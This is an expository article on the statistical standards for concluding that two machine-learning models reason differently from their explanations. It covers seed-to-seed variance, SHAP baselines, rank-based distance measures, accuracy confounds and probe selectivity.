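# Statistical standards for claiming that two models reason differently on the basis of their explanations

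## What it means to say that two models reason differently

Machine-learning models with millions or billions of parameters do not come with an account of how they reach their answers, so researchers produce explanations. An explanation is any output offered as such an account, whether it shows which inputs mattered, what information a model holds internally, or which of its parts produced the answer. Researchers often use explanations to compare models. A researcher explains two models, finds that the explanations differ, and concludes that the models reason differently. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), for instance, compares "the reasoning of two different classifiers" using maps of the pixels each one relied on.

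Reasoning here means the procedure that turns an input into an output. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same list but get there by different steps. Two models can likewise agree on every answer but compute it differently, and no accuracy score will reveal the difference. Explanations are appealing because they might reveal it, but they also vary when there is no meaningful difference in reasoning.

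Networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a training program's random choices, can produce explanations that are easy to tell apart. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained image classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Four were convolutional networks (the usual type of neural network for images) with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. Across seeds, networks of this design got 99.2 percent of the digits right, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points. Watson and colleagues then used SHAP, a popular explanation method, to score how much each pixel contributed to each network's answers. Finally, they trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to identify which of two networks had produced a given set of scores. It was right 97.3 to 97.9 percent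 of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Those are training accuracies averaged over ten folds, so they may slightly overstate how well it performs, but they are far above chance. Conventional significance tests gave p-values so small that the software rounded them to zero.

This result may show that the four networks reason differently in a narrow sense, since their scores differ systematically. But all four were trained with the same recipe, meaning everything that defines how a model is trained except the seed. If one of them had had a different architecture, the same test would have looked like overwhelming evidence that architecture changes reasoning, even though the evidence was just as strong when only the seed differed.

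### The kinds of explanation

SHAP scores are attributions, which means they estimate how much each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) contributed to one particular output. Some attribution methods measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, while others replace features and record how the output changes. Many need an attribution baseline, a reference input such as a blank image or an average row, because a contribution can only be measured relative to something.

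A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the subject of a sentence is plural, that layer contains the information, but the model may not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the known weaknesses of probing.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. Researchers usually find one by switching components off, or replacing their activations with those from a different input, and keeping the components for which this changes the network's behaviour.

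Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the first network's activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike many single neurons, stands for something a person can name, such as legal language or the colour red. They label the features by looking at the inputs that activate them.

Language models can also write out their reasoning, as steps before the answer or as a justification after it. This text is easy to read, but it is still an output, and the steps in it may not be the ones that produced the answer.

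### Three claims, three units of replication

"These models reason differently" can express at least three claims, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another. The claims differ in their unit of replication, which is what a researcher must independently repeat for the claim to generalise.

The narrowest claim is that two fixed models rely on different things over some population of inputs. An auditor choosing between two finished products needs no more than this. The unit of replication is the input, because only the sample of inputs could have come out differently. An input is a whole image or document, so counting each pixel as a separate observation would be a mistake. A few thousand inputs, drawn independently from the right population, are good evidence for a claim about two fixed models. The digit networks support such a claim because their SHAP scores differ.

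Most published conclusions are broader claims that a training method, a data set or an objective produces models that reason differently. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an artifact, such as a single trained model, and the procedure that created it. The paper studies BERT, a language model that features in thousands of research papers, most of them based on a small number of released copies. A finding about one copy applies to BERT's design only if it would also hold for copies trained with other random seeds.

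For a claim about recipes, the unit of replication is the run, meaning one model trained from the recipe with one seed. Biologists call the error of counting anything smaller pseudoreplication. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of a researcher who suspects that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. The researcher could weigh one male brain and one female brain five times each, or weigh five brains of each sex once. Both designs yield ten measurements, but the first cannot test the hypothesis because it includes only one animal of each sex. Similarly, explaining one run of each recipe on ten thousand inputs cannot test a claim about the recipes, because it still includes only one run of each.

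Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much is at stake. Let the quantity of interest be the share of attribution that falls on a photograph's background, away from the object. Say this share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points from photograph to photograph, while a run's average share has a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run. If a researcher explains R runs on the same n photographs, the standard error of the recipe's estimated average (its typical distance from the truth) is

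√(5²/R + 20²/n).

One run on 100 photographs gives 5.4 points. One run on 10,000 photographs gives 5.0, and so does one run on a million, because the first term does not contain n. Ten runs on 1,000 photographs each also require 10,000 explanations, but give 1.7.

A researcher who ignores variation between runs and calculates from the 10,000 photographs alone will get a standard error of 0.2 points. Under these assumptions, two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by 7 points. With a separate set of photographs for each run, that ordinary gap would look like 25 standard errors of the difference. The researcher can't estimate the variance between runs from a single run, because the formula for sample variance divides by the number of observations minus one, which is then zero.

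Counting replications is harder for language models, because developers usually pretrain them on a large body of general text and then fine-tune them on something narrower. Sellam and colleagues treat the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the choice of test examples as separate sources of randomness. Five fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model replicate only the fine-tuning. Replicating the pretraining takes a lot of computation. When Sellam and colleagues trained 25 versions of BERT from different seeds, each took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, even though BERT is tiny by current standards. Outsiders who study one of the largest commercial models have no second training run to compare it with, so the claims they can defend are mostly about that one trained model.

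The broadest claim is about architectures, for example that convolutional networks and transformers use different algorithms. Many runs of one recipe for each architecture will not establish it. Lazic and colleagues also note that comparing one strain of outbred mice with one strain of inbred mice cannot show that outbred mice are smarter, however many animals are tested, because any two strains may differ for reasons unrelated to inbreeding. The unit of replication there has to be the strain, just as it has to be the recipe when comparing architectures. Each architecture should therefore appear in several recipes that vary in size, training data and settings, with several runs of each. Replication alone still cannot show that the algorithms differ, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same model equally well.

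### Where the variation comes from

Part of the difference between two explanations comes from the method used to produce them. An exact SHAP calculation has to consider every combination of the other features, which for 20 features means 524,288 combinations per feature, so the software often uses random samples instead. Running it twice on the same model and input will then give different scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles this by giving the explainer a seed separate from the training seed and varying one while holding the other fixed. The same approach applies to other explanations, since a probe and a sparse autoencoder each have their own training seed, and a language model can write different reasoning each time it answers the same question.

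Unlike sampling noise, the explainer's settings change what the scores measure. In a linear model, the simplest case, a feature's SHAP score equals its weight times the feature's deviation from its average (Thackshanaramana, 2026, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*). Suppose a linear credit model gives a weight of 2 to years of employment, and an applicant has six years. If the reference group, or baseline, is all applicants, with an average of four years, the score is 2 × (6 − 4) = +4, and employment counts in the applicant's favour. If it is past successful applicants, with an average of nine years, the score is 2 × (6 − 9) = −6, and employment counts against the applicant. The model and the applicant have not changed, and neither score is wrong. More sampling reduces noise but cannot reconcile these two scores. Two models' scores are therefore not comparable if they were computed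 against different baselines, even if everything else matches.

Whether two models appear to reason differently can also depend on the inputs. Two image classifiers might rely on the same features in studio photographs and on different ones in cluttered street scenes, so the choice of test images can create or hide a difference. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) sorts comparisons by whether the model, the sample and the attribution method are the same. To compare models, a researcher keeps the sample and the method the same and changes only the model. The paper also notes that averaging over many samples reveals a difference only where two models consistently behave differently.

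The training seed, which was the source of variation in the digit networks, can control the network's initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separate these three sources by training 100 models for each while holding the other two fixed, plus 100 in which all three vary. A researcher who changes only the data order measures only part of the seed-to-seed spread, which is how far explanations differ between runs of the same training recipe, and may miss the larger part.

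The difference the researcher is looking for comes on top of these other differences, and simple subtraction will not isolate it. Because a distance cannot fall below zero, random noise in two explanations increases the average distance between them instead of canceling out. Two runs of the same recipe will nearly always show some distance, so zero is the wrong baseline for comparing two recipes.

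### Measuring the distance between explanations

An explanation distance measures how different two explanations are. For attributions, most researchers compare rankings, partly because raw scores from different methods are on different scales and partly because people read the rankings. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Twenty-one of them described the set of top features as the most critical piece of information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten.

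Take two credit models with seven input features, and rank the features for each by the size of their attributions.

| Feature | Rank in model A | Rank in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Existing debt | 2 | 3 |
| Age | 3 | 6 |
| Savings | 4 | 7 |
| Loan amount | 5 | 2 |
| Years in job | 6 | 4 |
| Housing | 7 | 5 |

Top-k overlap is the number of features that the two top-k lists share, divided by k. With k = 5, the lists share income, debt and loan amount, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists, which is seven here, and gives 3/7, or about 0.43. Subtracting either figure from one turns it into a distance. When both lists have length k, each measure can be calculated from the other, because m shared features give an overlap of m/k and a Jaccard index of m/(2k − m). The Jaccard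 index is lower than the overlap unless the lists match completely or share nothing, in which case the two are equal.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. For n features without ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The squared differences in the table add up to 36, so the correlation is 1 − 216/336, or about 0.36, and the distance is 0.64. Identical rankings have a distance of 0, and exactly reversed ones have a distance of 2. In a photograph with thousands of pixels, most pixels hardly matter, and differences in how they are ranked can outweigh agreement about the top ones. Top-k measures avoid that problem but require an arbitrary choice of k.

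These numbers mean little unless one knows how many features there are. Two top-five lists drawn at random from 100 features share 0.25 features on average, so three shared features would be striking agreement. But two top-five lists from seven features must share at least three, so the credit models' overlap of 0.6 is the lowest possible. Krishna and colleagues used the same combination, k = 5 with seven features, on a criminal-justice data set.

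Ranking features by size also ignores direction. Income could be the top feature in both models but count for the applicant in one and against the applicant in the other, which is why Krishna and colleagues define a separate measure of sign agreement. Hwang and colleagues note that even a small change in magnitudes can replace the top features, so similar raw scores don't guarantee the same top features.

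The set-based measures extend to circuits and sparse features, with components in place of input features, but only if the researcher can identify which components of the two models correspond. Unlike input features, internal components often have no obvious match, even between two runs of the same training recipe. For example, unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in the other.

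### Null hypotheses, p-values and confidence intervals

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what would be true if there were nothing of interest to find. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. By convention, researchers often call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, stresses that very little follows from a large p-value. It is an absence of evidence against the null hypothesis, and it may only mean that the experiment was too small. To show that two models reason alike, researchers need an equivalence test, which can support the claim that a difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

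How much we can learn from a p-value depends on the null hypothesis being tested. For the digit networks, one null hypothesis was that two networks' SHAP scores come from the same distribution. Hardly anyone would expect that to hold exactly for two separately trained networks, and with thousands of images a test will detect even a trivial difference. Watson and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They preferred the accuracy of their logistic regression to the p-values because p-values that are all zero cannot show how far apart two sets of explanations are.

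A confidence interval conveys the size of a difference. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value about 95 percent of the time over many repetitions of the experiment. In the photograph example, if each of two recipes has ten runs and its own set of 1,000 photographs, and the observed difference in background attribution is 7 points, the interval runs from roughly 2 to 12 points. An interval calculated wrongly, from 10,000 photographs and one run of each recipe, would run from about 6.4 to 7.6 points. It looks far more precise, but it describes the difference between two particular models rather than between the recipes.

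### Why accuracy has to match first

A confound is a difference between the things compared, other than the one under study, that could produce the result by itself. The most common confound in this field is unequal accuracy. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image. On pictures of sheep, the older model's attribution maps highlighted wool and grass, while the network's highlighted the animal's outline. The network was also far better at recognising sheep, with an average precision of 74.0 percent against 49.6. Bach and colleagues attribute the network's advantage largely to its use of shape. They may be right, but the maps alone cannot show whether the models differ in kind or whether one has only half learned the task. Maps from a single architecture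 stopped early in training might differ from those of the fully trained version in much the same way.

A model's accuracy also affects its attributions in a more mechanical way. An attribution map explains the score for one class. If one model calls a picture a sheep and the other calls it a dog, maps of their chosen answers explain different things, and this happens more often the weaker a model is. Matching labels help only partly, because SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. The pixel scores of a model that is 99 percent sure therefore generally have a larger total than those of a model that is 55 percent sure.

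Even measures of behaviour need to be corrected for chance agreement. Geirhos and colleagues calculate how often two models would both be right or both be wrong by chance. If their errors were independent, this rate would be p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the models' accuracies. Two models with 95 percent accuracy would agree in this sense on 90.5 percent of inputs, and two with 60 percent accuracy on 52 percent. Observed agreement of 90 percent would therefore be slightly below chance for the first pair and far above it for the second.

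The usual remedy is to restrict both the models and the inputs being compared. Apicella and colleagues include only models whose accuracy is within a set tolerance of the best in the pool, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, and compare explanations only where both models predict the same class. Thackshanaramana's stricter definition requires two models to agree on every example in the data set. Either approach narrows the claim. Inputs on which two models agree tend to be the easy ones, so if the models reason differently mainly on hard inputs, a comparison limited to inputs where they agree will understate the difference.

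## How much attribution scores vary

The training seed, the baseline, random sampling and the explainer's settings each affect an attribution score at a particular point in the calculation.

### How the calculation works

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Let d be the number of features, S a subset that leaves out feature j, and v(S) the output the model would give if it knew only the features in S. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, write the Shapley value of feature j in a form equivalent to

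φⱼ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all such subsets and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. The square bracket is what feature j adds when it joins S. The formula averages this contribution over all subsets of one size, and then over the sizes.

Most models cannot run with features missing, so the software must approximate v(S). It keeps the input's values for the features in S, fills in the others from background data, called the baseline, and averages the resulting outputs. SHAP usually draws the missing values from each feature's overall distribution, which can create unrealistic combinations, such as a two-metre-tall person who weighs 20 kilos. Other versions draw only values that are plausible given the known features. When features are correlated, the two approaches can give different scores for the same model.

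The simplest way to estimate feature j's score from sampled subsets is to average its contribution over n random ones, which gives a standard error proportional to 1/√n. KernelSHAP estimates all the scores at once by regression on the sampled subsets. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values without sampling subsets, but its results can still depend on a random choice of background data. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses a version with 100 randomly chosen background rows, and another 100 rows would give slightly different scores. In a linear model, the resulting standard error is a tenth of the feature's weight times the feature's standard deviation.

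Integrated gradients is a method for models with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a feature changes. It follows a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradient along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice, the software replaces the integral with the average gradient at m points on the line.

| What can change | Shapley-value methods | Integrated gradients |
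|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The model itself | The model itself |
| Baseline | The background data that fill in missing features | The starting point x′ |
| Explainer seed | Which subsets and background rows the software draws | No effect if the baseline is fixed |
| Sample size | Number of subsets and background rows | Number of steps m |
| Other settings | How to fill in missing features; whether to explain a probability or its log-odds | Whether to explain a probability or its log-odds |

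Changing only the baseline can reverse the order of two features. For example, a model might calculate a shipping charge by multiplying a parcel's weight in kilos by the number of zones it crosses. A 4-kilo parcel that crosses three zones then costs 12. The baseline could be a 2-kilo parcel that crosses one zone or a 1-kilo parcel that crosses two. Both cost 2, so the scores must account for a difference of 10 in either case.

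With the first baseline, raising the weight from 2 to 4 kilos adds 2 to the charge if the parcel crosses one zone and 6 if it crosses three, for an average of 4. Raising the number of zones from one to three adds 4 if the parcel weighs 2 kilos and 8 if it weighs 4, for an average of 6. The same steps with the second baseline give the other row of the table.

| Baseline | Score for weight | Score for zones | Total |
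|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kilos, 1 zone | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 kilo, 2 zones | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

Two researchers who explained this model against different baselines would report opposite rankings. Integrated gradients gives the same four scores here, although the two methods generally differ for more complicated functions. If the software uses m steps and takes the gradient at the end of each one, the total for the first baseline is 10 + 4/m, which is 14 with one step and 10.08 with 50. Checking the total can therefore detect too few steps but not an unsuitable baseline, because the exact scores add up to the correct total for both baselines.

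### Sampling noise and the top of the ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker provide a way to check whether sampling noise could have produced the top of a ranking. Their procedure starts from the estimated scores in descending order, x₁, x₂ and so on, with standard errors σ₁, σ₂ and so on. It compares the top feature with each rival j, under the null hypothesis that the rival's true score is at least as high. Choosing the winner after seeing the scores favours the winner, so the p-value takes into account that feature 1 came first:

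p₁ⱼ = [1 − Φ((x₁ − μ)/τ)] / [1 − Φ((η − μ)/τ)].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ = (σⱼ²x₁ + σ₁²xⱼ)/(σ₁² + σⱼ²) is a weighted average of the two scores, and τ² = σ₁⁴/(σ₁² + σⱼ²). The term η is the larger of μ and the highest score among the remaining features. If the largest p-value is at most the chosen error rate α, the top rank counts as verified. The procedure then compares the second feature with every feature below it, and continues down the list until a test fails. The probability that all the verified ranks are correct is at least 1 − α. A variant checks whether the top K features are the right ones, regardless of their order.

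When the runner-up has the largest p-value, the formula reduces to an ordinary two-sided test of the gap between the top two. Suppose three features score 0.50, 0.41 and 0.38, each with a standard error of 0.03, so the standard error of a difference is 0.042. The first gap is 2.1 standard errors (p = 0.03), which verifies the top rank at α = 0.05. The second is only 0.7 standard errors (p = 0.48), so the procedure stops without verifying the second rank. Verifying a gap of that size would take about eight times as many samples. But adding samples and retesting until the test succeeds raises the error rate. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that account for this. One uses a sequential test, and the other discards the samples for an undecided pair and draws new ones.

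The basic procedure was tested on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 inputs from each dataset explained 50 times. Its error rate never exceeded α in any of the 60 settings, but it could often verify little. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at α = 0.05.

The guarantee covers the explainer's sampling for one trained model and one choice of background data. When the scores are averages over many inputs, it can also cover the sampling of inputs. It does not cover retraining, so with enough samples the procedure will verify any ranking without ties, even one that another training run would reverse. Treating training runs as the samples would address this in principle, but the procedure assumes that the features' scores are independent. Across retrained models they often aren't, because when features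 are correlated, one tends to gain the credit that another loses.

### Explainer noise compared with differences between models

Sampling noise can be small compared with the differences between models. Thackshanaramana trained 360 models, using three seeds for each of five kinds of model on 24 tabular datasets. Four kinds were ensembles of decision trees and the fifth was logistic regression. When the explanation method was repeated ten times on the same input, the variance was 0.000 for TreeSHAP and 0.007 for KernelSHAP. The variance across models was 0.145, about twenty times the KernelSHAP figure. On inputs where all five models made the same prediction, the average rank correlation of attribution scores was 0.676 between two tree models but 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression.

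The disagreement often involved the features people would look at first. Thackshanaramana used a census dataset about income and explained 200 predictions on which a tree model and a logistic regression agreed. The two models' top three features differed in 99.5 percent of cases. The tree model mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age.

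These averages come from 93,510 comparisons that are not independent. Each explained input contributes ten correlations among the same five models, and all the inputs in a dataset share the same few trained models. The reported confidence interval of 0.257 to 0.265 for the gap between 0.676 and 0.415 is therefore far too narrow for a claim about tabular data in general. Thackshanaramana also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between datasets, which account for 62 percent of the variance that remains after separating the two types of pair. This makes the effective sample size closer to 24 than to 93,510. The gap is still convincing because it was significant in 23 of the 24 datasets.

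It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the models. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so the explainer changed along with the model. Low variance between repeats doesn't rule out a systematic difference between the two explainers. On five of the datasets, Thackshanaramana also explained every model with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs around one input. With LIME, the gap was 0.078 instead of 0.261. Thackshanaramana attributes the drop to LIME's linear approximations, which make different models look more alike. That may be right, but using one explainer instead of two could also have contributed.

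The main comparisons also pair different algorithms, so they don't measure how much two runs of one algorithm differ. A separate check on 20 datasets compared runs of XGBoost, a tree-model program, and found a correlation of exactly 1.000 between seeds. Thackshanaramana concludes that training variance explains none of the disagreement, but the runs were probably copies of the same model, because XGBoost's default settings use every row and column for each tree and leave the seed almost nothing to control. Two neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.552, compared with 0.509 between a neural network and either a tree model or a linear one. Switching from a neural network to another class of model therefore added little to the disagreement already found between neural networks.

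### Retraining with another seed

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, measured the effect of the seed on CamemBERT, a French BERT-family language model, in telling news reports from opinion pieces. They did 200 runs that differed only in their seed and kept 100 whose accuracies did not differ significantly. They explained only texts that all 100 classified the same way. Their attribution method passes the output back through the network layer by layer until each word has a share of it.

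One study compared fine-tuning a whole network with freezing the pretrained part and training only the classification layer on top. For one short text, it reduced each explanation to its seven highest-scoring words. The explanations from the 100 frozen models contained only ten different words in total, while those from the fully fine-tuned models contained most of the words in the text. Fine-tuning the whole network changes far more weights, so the random seed can have a larger effect.

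Bogaert and colleagues quantify the spread by correlating each run's word scores with the average explanation of other runs. They convert each correlation r to z = arctanh(r), which makes the distribution closer to normal, and calculate the mean z̄ and standard deviation s over the m runs. Applying tanh to both ends of z̄ ± 2s/√m gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval. The sample size is the number of runs, so a longer text does not necessarily narrow the interval.

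Individual runs correlate more strongly with an average of many runs than with each other, because averaging removes most of the noise in individual runs. If any two runs have a correlation of 0.49, each will have a correlation of about 0.70 (the square root of 0.49) with the average of many others. A researcher who uses one kind of correlation to measure the spread between seeds and the other to measure the difference between two recipes could easily mistake seed-to-seed spread for a recipe difference, or the reverse.

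The spread also depends on the text. Loncour (2025), in *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, used synthetic texts to look for what makes explanations unstable. The length and coherence of a text both affected stability, and texts without any words that distinguish the classes produced unstable explanations. On real datasets, task difficulty did not determine how stable the explanations were. A spread measured on one collection of texts may therefore be wrong for another, even if the models and their accuracy are the same.

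In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, to classify random strings of 20 words or punctuation marks. The labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn and the models performed at chance. For each model, they used ten seeds and six attribution methods, and recorded where in the string the highest-scoring token appeared. If the scores had no bias, each position would hold the highest-scoring token about equally often.

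The scores instead showed patterns that varied with the seed. Kamp and colleagues compared these patterns using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Two seeds differed by an average of 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, whereas choosing tokens at random would have produced a distance near zero. Attributions can therefore differ systematically between two runs even when neither has learned a useful way to do the task.

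### Correlated features and the first-mover effect

Correlated features make attributions especially sensitive to retraining. Gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, builds a model as a sum of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. In data on tumour cells, a cell's radius and perimeter carry almost the same information, so a tiny numerical difference can determine which one the first tree splits on. If it splits on radius, it removes part of the shared signal from the errors. Both features are then less useful to the next tree, but Caraker and colleagues argue that radius keeps a slight advantage, because the remaining errors reflect the way the first tree split it. Later trees therefore tend to split on radius again, and its share of the attribution grows, an effect they call first-mover bias. Another seed or a slightly different setting might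 have favoured perimeter, with almost the same predictions.

They tested the idea on synthetic data with 50 features in ten groups of five. Within each group, the features had a correlation of 0.9 and were equally important by design. As they added trees to a single model, a growing share of a group's importance went to one feature. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the SHAP scores, that share stayed flat.

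They also repeated each method 50 times on fresh data and compared the importance rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees, 0.958 for the best of 30 tuned models, and 0.977 for an average over 30 models that differed only in their seed. Large differences in importance between the groups keep all three correlations high. If every run randomly shuffled the five features within each group but kept the groups in order, the correlation would still be about 0.99, so 0.938 reflects a lot of reordering.

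Caraker and colleagues combined seven data seeds with seven model seeds to separate the effect of the model from that of the data. When they followed the usual workflow, tuning several models and explaining the best, the model seed accounted for 40.6 percent of the variance in importance and the data for 37.6 percent. They then replaced the single model with their own method, DASH, which trains 200 models with varied settings, selects a diverse set of the accurate ones, and averages their SHAP scores. This reduced the variation due to the model seed by 86 percent.

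The effect was larger on a real breast cancer dataset with 30 features, in which 21 pairs of features have correlations stronger than 0.9. With the data held fixed, rankings from repeated runs of the usual workflow had an average correlation of 0.376. DASH raised this to 0.925, and simply averaging over seeds raised it to about 0.86. The 0.376 reflects more than differences in seed, because each run of the workflow could also select a model with different settings.

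Averaging over K independent runs divides the variance due to retraining by K, but the result describes the training recipe rather than any one model. If half the runs rely on radius and half on perimeter, the average gives the two features equal weight, which no single run does. The average is still the right quantity for a claim about the recipe, though the two kinds of run are worth reporting alongside it. An auditor who has to explain one deployed model needs that model's own scores, even if its preference for radius was an accident of training. When comparing two models, first summing the scores within each group of correlated features should help, because first-mover bias mainly shifts credit within a group.

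### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods can rank the same model's features differently. In the thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) compared five explanation methods on models that predict how students will do in online courses. The methods disagreed systematically about the same students and models. Swamy then asked expert educators to judge the explanations. The educators thought the explanations could help them act, but disagreed about which ones to trust.

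In their experiments with random labels, Kamp and colleagues found that plain gradients, used directly as scores, were a clear outlier and strongly favoured the start of the string. On strings of periods and commas, their average distance from the other methods was 0.38 for BERT and 0.51 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.20 to 0.31 for the rest. Their scores were also the least evenly spread over positions. Two standard tests of an explanation's faithfulness, which remove either the top token or everything else and measure the change in the prediction, did not reveal this bias. They gave scores near zero for every method because the models had not learned to use any of the tokens.

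The choice of method can even reverse a comparison between models. On strings made up of "table", "the" and periods, Kamp and colleagues measured how far each model's top tokens departed from an even mix of the three. With five of the six methods, the departure was larger for ModernBERT than for BERT. With the sixth, a version of SHAP, it was smaller (0.03 for ModernBERT and 0.09 for BERT). Using the same method for both models makes a comparison fair, but the method's own bias toward certain tokens may still affect one model more than the other.

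### Where attributions stay stable

Attributions vary less when the task has a strong signal and researchers pool the scores into larger units. Kamp and colleagues also trained their models to detect statements about causes in real text, and both models did so almost perfectly. Each positive example contained three causal sentences, and they compared seeds by which sentence held the top-scoring word. The distance between seeds fell to between 0.03 and 0.15, partly because there were three possible positions instead of 20.

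In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) found stable results for images too. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. In the training data, 4,975 blond people were women and 25 were men, with the reverse imbalance among people who were not blond, so a network could use gender as a shortcut. They computed attributions with Grad-CAM, which uses one of a network's last layers to highlight the regions that contribute most to a class score. They divided each image into a grid, ranked the squares by their average attribution, and took each square's median rank over 1,000 test images.

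Achara and colleagues then compared these ranks with those of a network trained to recognise gender, after subtracting what each shared with a hair-colour network trained on more balanced data. The resulting correlation was 0.96 for one architecture and 0.85 for another, which suggests that the networks were using the shortcut. When the researchers retrained all three networks with different seeds, the correlation remained highly stable.

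That stability applies to a relationship between pooled rankings, but the maps for individual images may have changed a good deal from seed to seed. The setting was also favourable, since the shortcut was very strong and the cropped faces put the hair and chin in roughly the same squares every time. Achara and colleagues warn that the method needs this alignment. Because the results are pooled, they can support the conclusion that a network relies on the lower part of the face, but not that it relies on particular pixels in a particular photograph.

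## How much probe results vary

Probing requires researchers to train a second model, called a probe, whereas attribution methods calculate scores from an existing model. Researchers run a language model on text whose words have known labels, such as noun or verb, and save the activations from one layer. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the language model's weights, and measure the probe's accuracy on new text. The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe calculates Ah + b for an activation vector h, which gives one score per label, and converts the scores to probabilities. Training sets the numbers in A and b.

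*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a probing configuration by its task, the model that supplies the activations, and the classifier. The claim that model A encodes syntax better than model B therefore rests on comparing a classifier fitted to A's activations with another fitted to B's. The comparison can still be biased when both classifiers are of the same type, because that type may suit one model better.

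In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they passed ELMo's basic word vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe was 96.6 percent accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on the random network. A probe with a hidden layer reversed the order, with 97.0 percent on ELMo's second layer and 97.1 percent on the random network. These gaps are tiny, but a network that has learned nothing about context should not score about the same as a trained one.

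### Capacity, regularisation and control tasks

The random network does well because most words are nearly always used as the same part of speech. A probe that can identify a word from the network's activations can memorise the word's usual label, and a probe with more capacity can memorise more words.

Hewitt and Liang measure this with a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keep it the same throughout the text, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They then define

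selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For the probe with a hidden layer, the model with the higher accuracy has the lower selectivity:

| Source of activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On the random network's activations, the probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.1 percent accuracy is weak evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

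Selectivity also depends heavily on the probe. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2 percent and a selectivity of 26.0, while a probe with 1,000 hidden units had an accuracy of 97.3 percent and a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden units to ten raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not improve selectivity.

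Regularisation can favour one model merely because its activations are numerically larger. Weight decay penalises large weights, and a probe needs larger weights to produce the same predictions from smaller activations. The same penalty can therefore lower the score more for the model with smaller activations, unless the researcher first puts both models' activations on a common scale.

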